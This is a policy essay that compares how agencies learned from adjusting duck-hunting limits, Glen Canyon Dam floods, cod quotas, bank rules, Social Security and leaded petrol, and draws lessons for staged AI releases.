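A few agencies have adjusted the same policy for decades and left a detailed record of what they learned. US officials have used competing predictions to set duck-hunting seasons since 1995, and have released experimental floods from Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River since 1996. Canada changed its quota for northern cod in small steps until the stock collapsed in 1992. Government scientists collected data in all three cases, but agencies learned from it and adapted their policies much better for ducks than for cod, with the dam somewhere in between.

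### Four explanations for the number of ducks

The US Fish and Wildlife Service limits how many days hunters may shoot ducks and how many they may take each day. Biologists had long disagreed about what these limits achieve. Some thought hunting deaths were additive, meaning that every bird that dies in the hunting season leaves one fewer to breed in spring, as the biologist Jim Nichols explains on the Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 11*. Others thought they were compensatory, meaning that fewer birds would die of other causes as a result, at least up to some level of hunting. Biologists also disagreed about whether breeding success falls sharply or only slightly when ducks are crowded.

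Combining these views gives four models of the mallard, the most heavily hunted duck. In *A Revised Protocol for the Adaptive Harvest Management of Mid-continent Mallards*, Runge, Johnson and colleagues (2002) calculated that the best long-run harvest was 28% of adult males a year under one model and only 9% under another.

Instead of waiting for biologists to agree, the Service gave each model a weight of 25% in 1995 and began a yearly cycle, which Johnson (2001), in *Adaptive Harvest Management*, describes:

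1. Each May, survey crews count mallards and the ponds on the Canadian prairies where many of them breed.
2. A computer combines the four models according to their weights. It looks for the rules that give hunters the most ducks over the long run, but counts those ducks for less if the population is likely to fall below a goal, which was 8.7 million in 2001.
3. The Service consults the states and the public, and chooses the season.
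4. Each model predicts the next count.
5. When the next count comes in, models that predicted it well gain weight and the others lose it.

The computer produces a table that anyone can look up. In the 2001 table, a count of 6 million mallards meant a restrictive season if there were 3 million ponds, a moderate one if there were 4 million, and a liberal one if there were 5.5 million. In the states along the Mississippi, a restrictive season meant 30 days and three ducks a day, while a liberal one usually meant 60 days and six ducks a day. The crews counted 8.7 million mallards and 2.7 million ponds that year, so the season was liberal.

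This covers every step of the learning loop, and it sets the response before anyone knows the result. Officials can still depart from the table, but everyone can see when they do.

### One year's update

The 1999 count was the most informative of the programme's early years. Crews found 10.81 million mallards in the main survey area, far more than any model had predicted. The table below uses the figures that Runge and colleagues later recalculated. The likelihood measures how well the count fits a model's prediction, allowing for a typical forecasting error of about 17%.

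| Model | Weight before | Predicted mallards (millions) | Likelihood | Weight × likelihood | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory deaths, strong crowding effect | 22.4% | 7.43 | 0.14 | 0.031 | 6% |
| Compensatory deaths, weak crowding effect | 27.3% | 8.47 | 0.75 | 0.205 | 38% |
| Additive deaths, strong crowding effect | 22.2% | 7.63 | 0.21 | 0.047 | 9% |
| Additive deaths, weak crowding effect | 28.0% | 8.62 | 0.90 | 0.252 | 47% |

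A model's new weight is its old weight times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all four models, which is 0.535. For the last model, this is 0.252 divided by 0.535, or 47%. The count raised the combined weight of the two models with a weak crowding effect from 55% to 85%.

In each of the other five years from 1996 to 2001, the four likelihoods were so similar that the count barely changed the weights. Most of what the programme learned about crowding in those six years therefore came from one spring's surprising count. Even the best model's prediction that year was more than 2 million ducks too low. Three years later, in *Adaptive Harvest Management*, Johnson (2002) suspected that an environmental factor missing from all four models had produced the extra birds. If so, the count was weaker evidence about crowding than the calculation suggests. This method can show which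 of the listed explanations predicts best, but it can't show whether the list includes the right one.

### How the programme learned the wrong lesson

At the time, the programme had concluded the opposite. Its original calculations gave 97% of the weight in 2001 to the model with additive deaths and a strong crowding effect. The weights had shifted so quickly that the programme's scientists became suspicious and rechecked their data and methods.

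They found that their estimates of survival and breeding were too optimistic, which made the models' predicted populations 11% too high on average. The leading model had forecast well only because it happened to predict the slowest growth, which offset the bias in the data. The original method had also left out some sources of random error, which made a single year's count seem more decisive than it was.

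When the scientists corrected both problems and reused the same six years of counts, the 2001 weight on a strong crowding effect fell from 97% to 14%. The weight on additive deaths fell from almost 100% to 54%, so the programme was again nearly undecided on whether hunting reduces the number of ducks.

The mistake probably did little damage, since the forecasts behind the hunting rules had been fairly accurate. But it took seven years to correct, even in one of the best-monitored wildlife programmes in the world. The scientists could find it because they had published their predictions and could compare them with the counts. A regulator that recorded only its decisions could not have found it. *Evaluating Mallard Adaptive Management Models with Time Series* (Conn and Kendall, 2004) suggests further ways to make such false learning less likely.

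The revised weights then stabilised. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005) gave a weight of 91% to a weak crowding effect and 58% to additive deaths. In 2007 the weights still favoured both hypotheses, and according to *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, the change in weights had made the harvest policy more conservative than in the programme's early years.

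### Thirty years of liberal seasons

The more conservative policy has hardly restricted hunters. Brett Leach of the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission points out that liberal seasons have stayed in place since 1995, through high and low counts. Based on their simulations, Runge and colleagues had expected the 2001 weights to lead to liberal seasons in only about half of all years and no season at all in more than a fifth.

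Plentiful ducks explain part of the difference, but officials also changed the rules. In 2003, at the request of councils representing the states, the Service ruled out closing the season when there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Its analysis suggested that closures above that level were unnecessary for a sustainable harvest. Congress also let some southern states choose later but shorter seasons in 1998, and a 2019 law led the Service to set the closing date at 31 January nationwide.

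The counts are now low again. HuntingLife, a hunting website, reports 5.9 million mallards in 2026, 11% fewer than in 2025 and 26% below the long-term average. It still expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons for 2027–28, though the limit in the Atlantic states will be three mallards a day. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, scientists blame the decline on drought and the loss of wetlands, and say hunting has far less influence at current levels.

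They may well be right, but the programme has never tested this directly. Every season under the current system has been liberal, so the programme has no harvest data from a moderate or restrictive season and has to estimate the effects of one. Passive learning caused the same problem in the salmon example. In a 2001 report, Johnson asked whether the programme should pursue learning more aggressively, but it was still learning passively in 2025.

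The last restrictive seasons, from 1988 to 1993, don't settle the question either. Mallards in the main survey area rose from 6 million in 1992 to 10.8 million in 1999, but a long prairie drought also ended during those years, so the restrictions may not have caused the increase. Lee warns that agencies usually act when conditions are extreme, and that extreme conditions tend to be followed by more normal ones whatever the agency does. He calls the false conclusions that result "superstitious learning".

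The loop has also slowed. In 2001, the spring count determined the rules for that autumn. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) is meant to inform the 2027–28 season, so more than a year passes between the count and the hunting. That is probably acceptable for mallards. During the pandemic, the Service managed without surveys for two years by using its models to estimate the missing counts.

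Johnson and Pine report that managers also came to see the size of the harvest as a poor substitute for what hunters valued, which was taking part and enjoying it. This led them to reconsider their objectives, options and models. They have had less success changing who makes decisions. A 2012 plan called for managing hunting and habitat together, but different authorities still run the two, through informal networks without shared decision rules. If wetlands matter more than hunting, this is a serious gap, because the best-informed part of the system controls the less important cause. Fred Johnson, the main author of the 2001 and 2002 reports, helped build the programme he criticises here.

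### Floods from Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam, which began holding back the Colorado River in 1963, stands just upstream of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. It traps nearly all the sand that the river used to bring from upstream, so the canyon's sandbars, which campers and wildlife use, have shrunk. The dam also made the river colder and clearer, which harmed native fish such as the humpback chub. In 1992 Congress told the Interior Department to operate the dam in ways that protect the canyon, and a formal adaptive management programme followed in 1997.

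The first experimental flood took place in March and April 1996. For seven days, operators released 45,000 cubic feet of water per second, well above what the power plant could handle. Scientists expected the flood to pick up sand that had collected on the riverbed over several years and leave it along the banks.

The sandbars grew at first, but many eroded within months. Scientists found that much of the new sand had come from the lower parts of existing sandbars, not from the riverbed. The tributaries below the dam still supplied sand, but the river washed most of it away within weeks or months, so no large store built up. A flood would help only if it came soon after a tributary delivered fresh sand.

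This discovery changed policy. The Interior Department timed floods in November 2004 and March 2008 to follow new deliveries of sand. In 2012 it adopted a standing protocol under which measured sand deliveries could trigger a flood, and it released five between 2012 and 2018. The sandbars generally grew after these floods and eroded between them. The department did learn from its tests, but it took 16 years to get from the first one to a routine policy.

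### Why the fish were harder to understand

The programme could learn about sand fairly easily because a flood moves it within days, and surveyors can measure a sandbar before and after. Fish take years to respond, and by then other things have changed. Scientists also have no second Grand Canyon to leave alone for comparison.

From 2003 to 2006, crews removed thousands of rainbow trout from a stretch of river near the main spawning ground of the humpback chub. The trout, which are not native to the river, eat young chub and compete with them for food. Trout numbers fell and chub numbers improved, as the managers had hoped. But drought had lowered the reservoir behind the dam, so the dam was releasing warmer water, which chub prefer. Trout were also declining in a stretch where the crews had not removed any. Coggins, Yard and Pine (2011) subtitled their study of the removals "An Effective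 Program or Serendipitous Timing?" More monitoring of the same stretch would not have shown whether the removals had helped the chub, because the water had warmed during the same years.

The floods caused another conflict. The March 2008 flood was good for beaches, but it helped young trout survive and so may have been bad for the chub. Some people also wanted the trout there, because anglers fish for them just below the dam. The Zuni, for whom the canyon is sacred, objected to killing fish in it. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, found that disputes between different ecological values had become a bigger barrier to changing policy than the familiar disputes between nature and industry. Even with better evidence about trout and chub, the managers would still have to decide how to weigh an anglers' fishery against a sacred place.

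### What law and electricity allow

The dam's owners cannot simply test the flows they would learn most from. Agreements and laws on sharing the Colorado's water largely determine how much the dam releases in a year, so the programme mostly changes the timing. Large floods also have to bypass the turbines, and that water generates no electricity, which gives utilities that buy the dam's power a reason to oppose them. Several states also objected, arguing that federal law discouraged bypassing the power plant. Under the rules adopted in 1996, later floods were supposed to happen only when the reservoir was nearly full and extra water had to be released anyway. Those years did not necessarily bring fresh sand, so the floods of 2004 and 2008 needed separate approval.

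Drought has since made the choice harder. The department held no floods from 2019 to 2022, even though storms in 2021 delivered a great deal of sand. It released a three-day flood in April 2023, and inspectors then found damage in the pipes that carry water around the turbines. Smallmouth bass, a predator, had come through the dam from the shrinking reservoir, and in July 2024 the department approved using the same pipes to cool the river and stop the bass from breeding downstream. In spring 2025 it decided against another flood while workers relined the pipes.

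Johnson and Pine use the bass to show how urgency can hinder learning. Officials facing an invasion want one authoritative prediction of how bad it will be and which action will stop it. Johnson and Pine would prefer them to test competing explanations, as in any adaptive programme. That is sensible, but officials can't wait several seasons for results if the bass may establish themselves in one season. They would need to take a protective first step and learn from it.

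### Small changes in the cod quota

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. In 1968 the catch, taken mostly by foreign trawlers, reached a record of about 800,000 tonnes. It then fell steeply. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. It set a quota of 135,000 tonnes for 1978 and raised it in steps to 266,000 tonnes by 1984, as government scientists reported that the stock was recovering.

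The scientists had overestimated the stock. Early in 1989 they cut their estimate sharply and calculated that the government's usual target now implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister, worried about jobs, set the quota at 235,000 tonnes. It was about 199,000 tonnes in 1990 and 190,000 in 1991. On 2 July 1992, the government closed the fishery. About 30,000 people lost their work, and by the mid-1990s the stock had shrunk to about 1% of its size in the early 1960s.

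Overfishing can get worse despite small cuts of this kind. Suppose a stock of 1 million tonnes supports a catch of 200,000 tonnes, or 20%. If the stock halves and the government cuts the quota by 12%, to 176,000 tonnes, boats will take 35% of the remaining fish. The share caught has risen by three-quarters, even though the government cut the quota and probably faced angry protests for doing so.

### Why the catches looked healthy

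Scientists estimated the stock from research surveys and the trawlers' hourly catch. Catch rates are cheap to collect, but Walters warns that relying on their trend has "a nasty way of overestimating abundance". He adds that other detailed data, such as the ages of the fish, don't remove the error.

This happens because cod gather in dense shoals, and trawler captains go where the shoals are. As a stock shrinks, it may occupy a smaller area while the remaining shoals stay dense, so an hour's fishing still fills the net.

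A simple formula shows how large the error can be. Suppose the catch rate is proportional to N^β, where N is the number of fish and β reflects how closely catches follow abundance. If β is 1, the catch rate falls as fast as the stock. If β is 0.5, a 75% fall in the stock reduces the catch rate by only 50%. If better sonar, for example, also makes captains 5% more efficient each year, their catch rate is multiplied by about 1.6 after ten years, and the 75% decline in fish appears as a decline of just 19%. These numbers are invented, but the bias runs in the same direction whenever boats can find the remaining fish.

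Inshore fishers, who used small boats and fixed traps, could not follow the shoals, and in the 1980s they complained that their catches were falling. Their association commissioned a report in 1986 that challenged the official estimates. The complaint reached the government several years before the collapse, but officials trusted the offshore data more. The third link of the learning loop needs an authority that both receives a warning and takes it seriously.

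### The ratchet

Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993) describe a "ratchet effect" in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation*. Fish stocks vary naturally, and a run of good years encourages companies to buy boats and build processing plants. When stocks return to normal, the industry has debts to pay and workers to keep, so it asks the government for help. The government provides supposedly temporary subsidies, which keep too many boats at sea. Because nothing limits investment in good years and strong pressure prevents cuts in bad ones, governments raise quotas easily but are slow to lower them.

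Newfoundland fits this pattern well. The fishing industry expanded after 1977 because it expected plentiful cod, and many coastal towns had little other employment. By 1989, halving the quota would have closed plants immediately, while the scientists' estimate could still have proved too pessimistic. Because the minister's choice was understandable, the ratchet is hard to prevent by appointing better ministers. The government could legally have cut the quota to any level, so the case also shows how a reversible policy can become irreversible in practice.

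Ludwig and colleagues concluded that governments should act before scientists reach a consensus, because natural variation can hide overfishing until it is severe. Even after northern cod collapsed, scientists disagreed about the cause. Some blamed unusually cold water, while Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing was responsible.

Canada managed the cod in steps but never ran designed experiments, such as fishing some areas lightly and others heavily to compare them. It also had no binding rule that would halve the quota if the stock estimate halved. The collapse is therefore strong evidence against relying on frequent adjustment alone, but we can learn little from it about adaptive management. Even so, an experiment might not have saved the stock. The scientists had a much better estimate in 1989, and the government only partly followed it.

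The government had expected the closure to last two years. It officially lasted 32, though the government allowed some smaller fisheries during that time. In June 2024 the government ended the moratorium and set a Canadian quota of 18,000 tonnes, against the advice of officials in its fisheries department. It raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes for 2025, about a seventh of the level in the mid-1980s.

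The government now places the stock in its "cautious zone", below healthy but above the level at which it expects serious harm. The stock reached this zone partly because scientists lowered that level in 2023, after extending their model back to 1954. Using more history is a reasonable way to set a threshold, but readers who looked only at the category would not know that the status improved without any sudden increase in fish.

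### Why the outcomes differed

The table compares the conditions in the three cases with those of a typical AI release.

| Condition | Ducks | Glen Canyon | Cod before 1992 | AI releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of evidence | Government surveys | Government surveys | Research surveys and trawlers' catch rates | Largely developers' own records |
| Competing predictions in writing | Yes, every year | For some questions | No | Rarely |
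| Response agreed in advance | Yes | For sand, since 2012 | A target that ministers could override | Rarely, outside developers' own policies |
| Usual way to compare effects | Four models against one count | Before and after | One year against another | Before and after, if anyone kept a record |
| Ease of reversal | New rules each year | Depends on water, law and the pipes | Easy in law, very hard in politics | Easy for a hosted model, impossible for an open-weight one |

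The duck programme had the best methods of the three, but it had the easiest job. Hunters want plenty of ducks next year as much as the government does, and a normal season takes only about one in nine adult male mallards. Most importantly, the rules have never required hunters to give up much, so nobody knows whether Congress and the states would accept a 30-day season if the table prescribed one. The duck programme has not faced anything like the decision of the cod scientists, who had to recommend a cut that would put thousands of people out of work.

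AI releases share some of the advantages of duck hunting rules. They happen often, and a developer can change a model on its own computers faster than a government can change a hunting season. But the incentives are closer to those in the cod fishery, since companies invest heavily before anyone knows the harms, and customers come to depend on the products. The evidence has a similar flaw too, because a company's usage figures come from people who found the product worth using, much as the catch rates came from boats that had found fish. Institutions that want to know how pupils or workers are doing would also need to look at those who have stopped complaining or dropped out.

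Of the three cases, Glen Canyon is the closest to AI in how well effects can be traced to their causes. Surveyors can measure a sandbar after a flood, and a school can measure how a new AI tutor affects this week's homework. But the school will struggle to tell how several years of AI have affected its pupils' reading, because phones, teaching and the models themselves will also have changed.

Learning is also harder with AI than in the three cases because evidence about one model may be of little use in judging the next. A mallard in 2026, by contrast, is much the same animal as a mallard in 1995, so thirty years of counts bear on the same questions. Institutions would do better to keep measuring the same thing as models change, such as how well pupils write without help under supervision. They could repeat that test every year, whichever model pupils are using, just as the survey crews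 repeat their count each May.

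## Policy histories of drift, capture and lock-in

An agency can measure the same thing every year without acting on the results. Drift, capture and lock-in are all well documented in US policy. When the US removed lead from petrol, however, the government measured the effect of its steps and then acted on what it found.

### Drift in American health insurance

*Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) argues that the main US welfare programmes kept their rules but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, a process Hacker called drift. It argues that this was a large change, which many political scientists had missed. By the late 1990s they thought the welfare state was stable, because conservatives had tried to cut its main programmes and mostly failed.

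Drift begins when conditions change and a rule no longer does what the legislature that wrote it wanted. Somebody proposes an update, and people who benefit from the outdated rule block it. They can do this without enough votes to pass a law of their own. Blocking a bill is fairly easy in the United States, where either chamber of Congress can stop it and the president can veto it.

Hacker's main example began with a minor clause in a 1974 law on pensions and other workplace benefits. Until then, the states had regulated private health insurance, and insurers usually covered many workplaces together. The clause exempted employers from state rules if they paid their workers' medical bills directly. Hardly anyone noticed it at the time, but large employers soon rushed to insure themselves, partly to escape those rules and partly to stop sharing costs with other firms.

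A health insurer might cover two firms of equal size. Each worker at the first costs $2,000 a year to cover, and each worker at the second, where workers are older, costs $6,000, so the insurer charges both firms $4,000 per worker. If the first firm leaves to insure itself, its costs halve and the second firm's premium rises to $6,000 per worker. The second firm may then drop its health plan.

Between 1979 and 1998, the share of US workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. States that wanted to respond could not regulate self-insured plans, and employers lobbied successfully to keep those plans exempt from state regulation. President Clinton's attempt to extend coverage nationally in the early 1990s failed in Congress.

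The exemption did not cause most of this decline. Hacker gives more weight to medical costs, which rose much faster than typical wages, and he also mentions weaker unions and changes in the kinds of jobs people did. He argues that government had chances to adapt and political opponents stopped it. This is convincing for the exemption, which employers openly defended, but less so for the Clinton plan, because people could oppose that plan without wanting coverage to shrink. Hacker accepts that some drift is inadvertent.

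Anyone who followed only changes in the law would have missed this drift. A rule is probably drifting if its wording stays the same while the outcome it was meant to secure gets worse, especially if attempts to update it keep failing. To notice this, an institution has to record what the rule is for and measure that outcome, because people may be complying fully with a rule that no longer works.

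### Long inattention and sudden corrections

Congress eventually made a large correction with the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health coverage to millions of people. Government policy often goes through long periods of small adjustments broken by occasional large changes. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and the best evidence for it comes from budgets.

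*Discrediting the Status Quo* (Baumgartner, 2012) examined almost 4,000 yearly changes across about 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The vast majority fell between a 5% cut and a 15% rise, but surprisingly many were huge, including some rises of more than 150%. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. Local governments' budgets changed less abruptly than national ones.

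Baumgartner argues that officials normally assume the current policy works and have good arguments for leaving it alone. They can discount a little contrary evidence if they are confident in their earlier judgement. Once something discredits the policy, as the 2007 financial crisis discredited mortgage regulation, they consider changes that nobody would have taken seriously a year before.

If this is right, it seriously weakens the case that institutions will learn from AI while the stakes are low, because that is when they pay least attention. An education ministry, for example, might act only when the share of machine-written essays is 10 percentage points above what it regards as normal. If each new model adds 3 points, a ministry that measures from a fixed baseline will act after the fourth model, when the share has risen by 12 points. But if the ministry comes to regard each new level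 as normal, it will only ever see a rise of 3 points and will never act. It would have acted immediately if a single model had added all 12 points.

However, budgets can also jump because circumstances change suddenly. Wars explain many of the largest changes in total US spending since 1791. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* criticises the usual inference from budget data for assuming that the pressures on government follow a bell curve. If those pressures come in bursts, even a government that responded in exact proportion to them would have an uneven budget.

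Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues found more friction at later stages of policymaking than at earlier ones in the United States, Belgium and Denmark (*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, 2009). Uneven events alone would not obviously produce that difference, so it is some evidence that institutions add to the unevenness of policy change. It also suggests that hearings and debates about AI are a poor guide to how soon a government will change its laws or spending.

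### A limit on banks that kept rising

Updating a rule regularly prevents drift, but it also gives regulated firms regular chances to weaken the rule. In capture, the regulator gradually comes to see the problem as the firms do, even if nobody takes a bribe. The regulator depends on the firms for much of its evidence, and firms that stand to gain a lot take part in every decision, while each member of the public has too little at stake to follow it.

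The US limit on banks' securities business could be an example. In 1933, Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act to separate ordinary banking from investment banking. One section barred banks from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in underwriting securities (buying new shares and bonds from their issuers to resell) and trading them. Congress did not define "engaged principally", so the Federal Reserve had to decide how much of this business an affiliate could do.

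In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that a bank's affiliate could comply with Section 20 of the Glass-Steagall Act if it earned no more than 5% to 10% of its revenue from securities that banks themselves could not handle. The Fed set the limit at 5% while it gained experience, then raised it to 10% in 1989. In December 1996 it raised the limit to 25%, effective March 1997, and in 1999 Congress repealed Section 20.

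These steps were larger than they look. If an affiliate earned $900 million from unrestricted business, such as trading government bonds, the 5% limit allowed it to earn about $47 million from restricted securities. At 10% it could earn $100 million, and at 25% it could earn $300 million, more than six times the amount allowed at 5%.

The Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) gives reasons to read this as learning. By then, officials had supervised these affiliates for nine years, and 41 were in business. Critics pointed to a few scandals and violations, but the officials judged them isolated and found that none cast doubt on the safety of underwriting. They also cited research suggesting that bank affiliates' underwriting before 1933 had been no worse than independent firms', which undermined one of the original reasons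 for the law.

Officials had also learned that the limit no longer measured what they wanted it to. Competition had cut brokers' commissions, so affiliates earned less from the same amount of unrestricted work. If the $900 million in the example fell by half, an affiliate with $100 million of restricted revenue would see its share rise from 10% to 18% without underwriting any more bonds. The 10% limit had therefore drifted in a direction that hurt the banks. None of the opponents who wrote to the Federal Reserve disputed this analysis. The banks did not get everything they wanted, since several had asked for a limit of around 50%.

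The evidence for capture is mostly about who supplied the information and what they had to gain. Of the 42 public comments on the proposal, 26 came from banks and their trade groups and one came from a community group. Banks also confirmed from their own accounts that the old limit had become too tight. The Federal Reserve reversed its 1987 position that anything above 10% would count as a "substantial" activity. The market changes justify some increase, but not necessarily one to 25%, because the Federal Reserve's order doesn't calculate how much they had distorted the limit.

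The Federal Reserve was loosening other safeguards too. FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping* explains that the Fed had imposed 28 "firewalls" between banks and their securities affiliates. The Fed proposed removing several of them alongside the higher limit, according to American Banker's *Fed Proposes Boosting Cap On Securities Units' Income*. If something had then gone wrong, investigators would have struggled to tell which change was responsible.

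Nine years without a serious failure are also weak evidence, because even if the chance of one were 5% each year, there would be a 63% chance of seeing none in that time. The 2008 financial crisis is not conclusive evidence either, because some of the firms that collapsed, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, were independent investment banks, which the 1933 law would have allowed.

The comments are not strong evidence of capture by themselves, because the main opponents were securities firms that wanted to keep banks out of their market. But their trade association made one point that did not depend on this rivalry. Each concession can change who will bargain for the next one, and the association warned that banks would lose interest in a broader reform law once they had got much of what they wanted through the regulator.

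On balance, the step to 10% looks like planned learning, though it followed only two years of experience. The step to 25% looks more like a mixture of learning and capture. Officials had found a real fault in the limit, but the banks supplied much of the evidence and had the most to gain from a generous correction.

A regulator that starts cautiously and finds no problems ought to relax its rule, so loosening at every review does not prove capture. The loosening is more worrying if the regulator never said what result would make it tighten the rule, and if nobody without a stake in the answer checked the evidence. When the Federal Reserve recounted the history of its limit, it mentioned no result that would have made it return the limit to 5%.

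### Why politics is prone to lock-in

Lock-in can occur even if the regulator is independent and knows that a policy has problems. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains lock-in using the economic idea of increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes staying on it more attractive than leaving.

He illustrated this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 50% to 67%. By the hundredth draw, one more ball changes the chance by less than 1 percentage point. The mixture eventually settles at a proportion that depends heavily on a few early draws. A subsidy or a rule likewise has most influence early on, as in Collingridge's dilemma of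 control.

Economists had used increasing returns to explain why some technologies persist. A technology can have high set-up costs, users get better at it with practice, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people choose whatever they expect to win. Pierson argued that four features make politics at least as prone to the same process:

1. **Collective action.** What people achieve in politics depends on what others do, so they tend to join parties and groups that already look likely to succeed.
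2. **Many binding institutions.** Laws apply to people who dislike them, and few can simply move to a competitor. People then build careers, skills and plans around those laws.
3. **Unequal power.** A group that gains authority can use it to change the rules in its own favour, which gives it still more authority.
4. **Complexity.** Politics has no equivalent of prices or profits to show clearly what is working. Causes and effects are far apart, and people tend to discard evidence that contradicts what they already believe.

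The last of these directly concerns trial and error. Pierson allowed that governments learn, but he thought nobody should assume they will. Even when they do, the drawbacks of changing course fall on politicians now, while the benefits arrive after they have left office. Many rules are also hard to change because the people who made them wanted to bind their successors.

Some economists doubt that lock-in is common, because investors can profit by backing a better technology before it catches on. Pierson replied that political institutions are different, because nobody can patent a better constitution. His argument is mainly theoretical, and he did not measure how often governments get stuck. He also gave the British government's switch to metric units as a counterexample. Governments can force everyone to change at once, which is difficult in markets, but he expected this to work mainly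 when switching is easy.

### Social Security and the cost of leaving

Social Security, the US public pension system, is expensive to replace with private pensions because today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If workers pay 12% of their wages into the system and would need to save another 12% for their own pensions, the generation that made the switch would pay 24%. This cost has grown as the number of people receiving benefits has risen from about 220,000 in 1940 to around 70 million now.

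The system also created its own defenders. Pierson's *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996) explains that politicians who create a benefit want credit for it, while those who cut one mainly try to avoid blame. Conservatives who could not replace Social Security expanded tax breaks for private retirement accounts alongside it, a strategy Hacker calls layering.

Policymakers knew about Social Security's long-term shortfall because government actuaries publish long-range forecasts of its finances every year. In 1981 an adviser asked President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, to deal with it, and Stockman replied that he did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Congress acted two years later, when the system was months from being unable to pay full benefits. It raised taxes and scheduled a slow increase in the retirement age, but kept the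 basic design.

Lock-in is sometimes useful. Pensioners can rely on Social Security because no president can easily abolish it. But a government that wants to learn by trying a policy should be wary of making it hard to reverse before knowing whether it works. One warning sign is that reversing the policy gets harder at every review, as Canada found with its cod quotas. Another is that supporters defend the policy by talking more about the disruption of ending it and less about its benefits.

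### How the United States removed lead from petrol

Institutions failed to learn from the early harm caused by leaded petrol. Refiners started adding lead in the 1920s, mainly to improve engine performance. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the additive soon poisoned a group of workers at a New Jersey refinery, killing five. Production stopped briefly and then resumed. The federal government did not successfully regulate lead in petrol for another fifty years.

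In 1973, when petrol contained an average of 2 to 3 grams of lead per gallon, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first standards for reducing it. From 1975 new cars had catalytic converters, which needed lead-free fuel. Federal survey teams measured lead in the blood of people across the country. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that lead in petrol fell by 50% and lead in people's blood by 37% between 1976 and 1980, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*.

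Lead use then turned out higher than the EPA had expected. According to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the EPA's explanations were that some drivers were putting leaded petrol in cars that needed unleaded, total demand for petrol was higher than forecast, and people were keeping old cars for longer. The EPA had been relying partly on those old cars going out of use.

In August 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a lead limit of 0.10 grams per gallon for leaded petrol, to take effect in 1986 or after a gradual reduction ending in 1988. In March 1985 it chose the faster option, announcing that the limit would fall from 1.10 grams to 0.50 in July and to 0.10 in January 1986 (EPA, 1985). This cut the limit by about 90% in ten months, after more than a decade of smaller reductions.

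A cut that large could have damaged engines, so the EPA looked for evidence beforehand. Studies suggested that engines designed for leaded petrol needed at most 0.07 grams per gallon. The Army and the Postal Service had already switched large fleets to unleaded petrol without significant problems, according to the GAO's *Air Pollution*. Farmers still worried about their machinery, and the EPA agreed to test farm engines and reconsider the limit if necessary. Refiners could save or trade credits for using less lead than the rules allowed, which helped those that needed more time to adjust.

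*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, by two officials who worked on an early lead rule, reports that the share of young children with elevated blood lead fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Less lead in food and paint contributed, but the reduction of lead in petrol was probably the main cause, because blood lead fell soon after petrol lead did in countries on six continents. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (2026) also found a steep decline in the lead in old hair samples, although smelters near the people it studied had also closed.

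The companies that made lead additives tried to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the environmental group EDF (2011). But each year more cars had catalytic converters, which leaded petrol would ruin, so going back became less practical. This lock-in helped public health, but leaded petrol remained legal for ordinary road vehicles until 1996, and the reductions could not undo the harm to children who had already grown up with it.

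### Who measured, who decided and what could be undone

| Case | Who measured | Who decided | Could a step be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance (drift) | Researchers, using surveys of workers | Employers, while Congress left the exemption in place | Yes in law, but organised employers resisted |
| Bank securities limit (possible capture) | The Federal Reserve, partly from banks' accounts | The Federal Reserve, then Congress | Yes in law, but less easily as banks built up the business |
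| Social Security (lock-in) | Government actuaries | Congress | Only at great cost to workers or pensioners |
| Lead in petrol (success) | Federal health surveys and the EPA | The EPA | The limits could, but the harm to children could not |

Measurement alone does not explain why lead policy succeeded, since the government also had good figures on pensions and researchers could see health coverage falling. The EPA could also tighten the limit on lead itself, without waiting for Congress to pass a new law each time, and drivers already had a working replacement. Blood tests measured the harm directly, and the companies selling lead did not control the results. The Federal Reserve also had the authority to act, but the banks it supervised supplied much of its evidence.

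These are four American cases with known endings, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. Lead was also unusually easy to learn about, and most effects of AI are harder to trace. Lead is a single substance, laboratories could find it in a drop of blood, and exposure fell soon after refiners used less of it.

The lead case also complicates the argument for small steps, because gradual change was much more useful for finding out what lead was doing than for stopping it. Early, small reductions helped researchers link petrol to blood lead, but the EPA responded to that evidence with a very large reduction.

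## AI rollouts run by companies and by regulators

In most AI releases, the developer decides when to take the next step and holds the records that would show whether the last step did harm, which was not the case when lead was removed from petrol. Driverless cars and some medical AI systems are exceptions, having reached the public through stages that a regulator sets or through a controlled trial.

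### GPT-2 in four sizes

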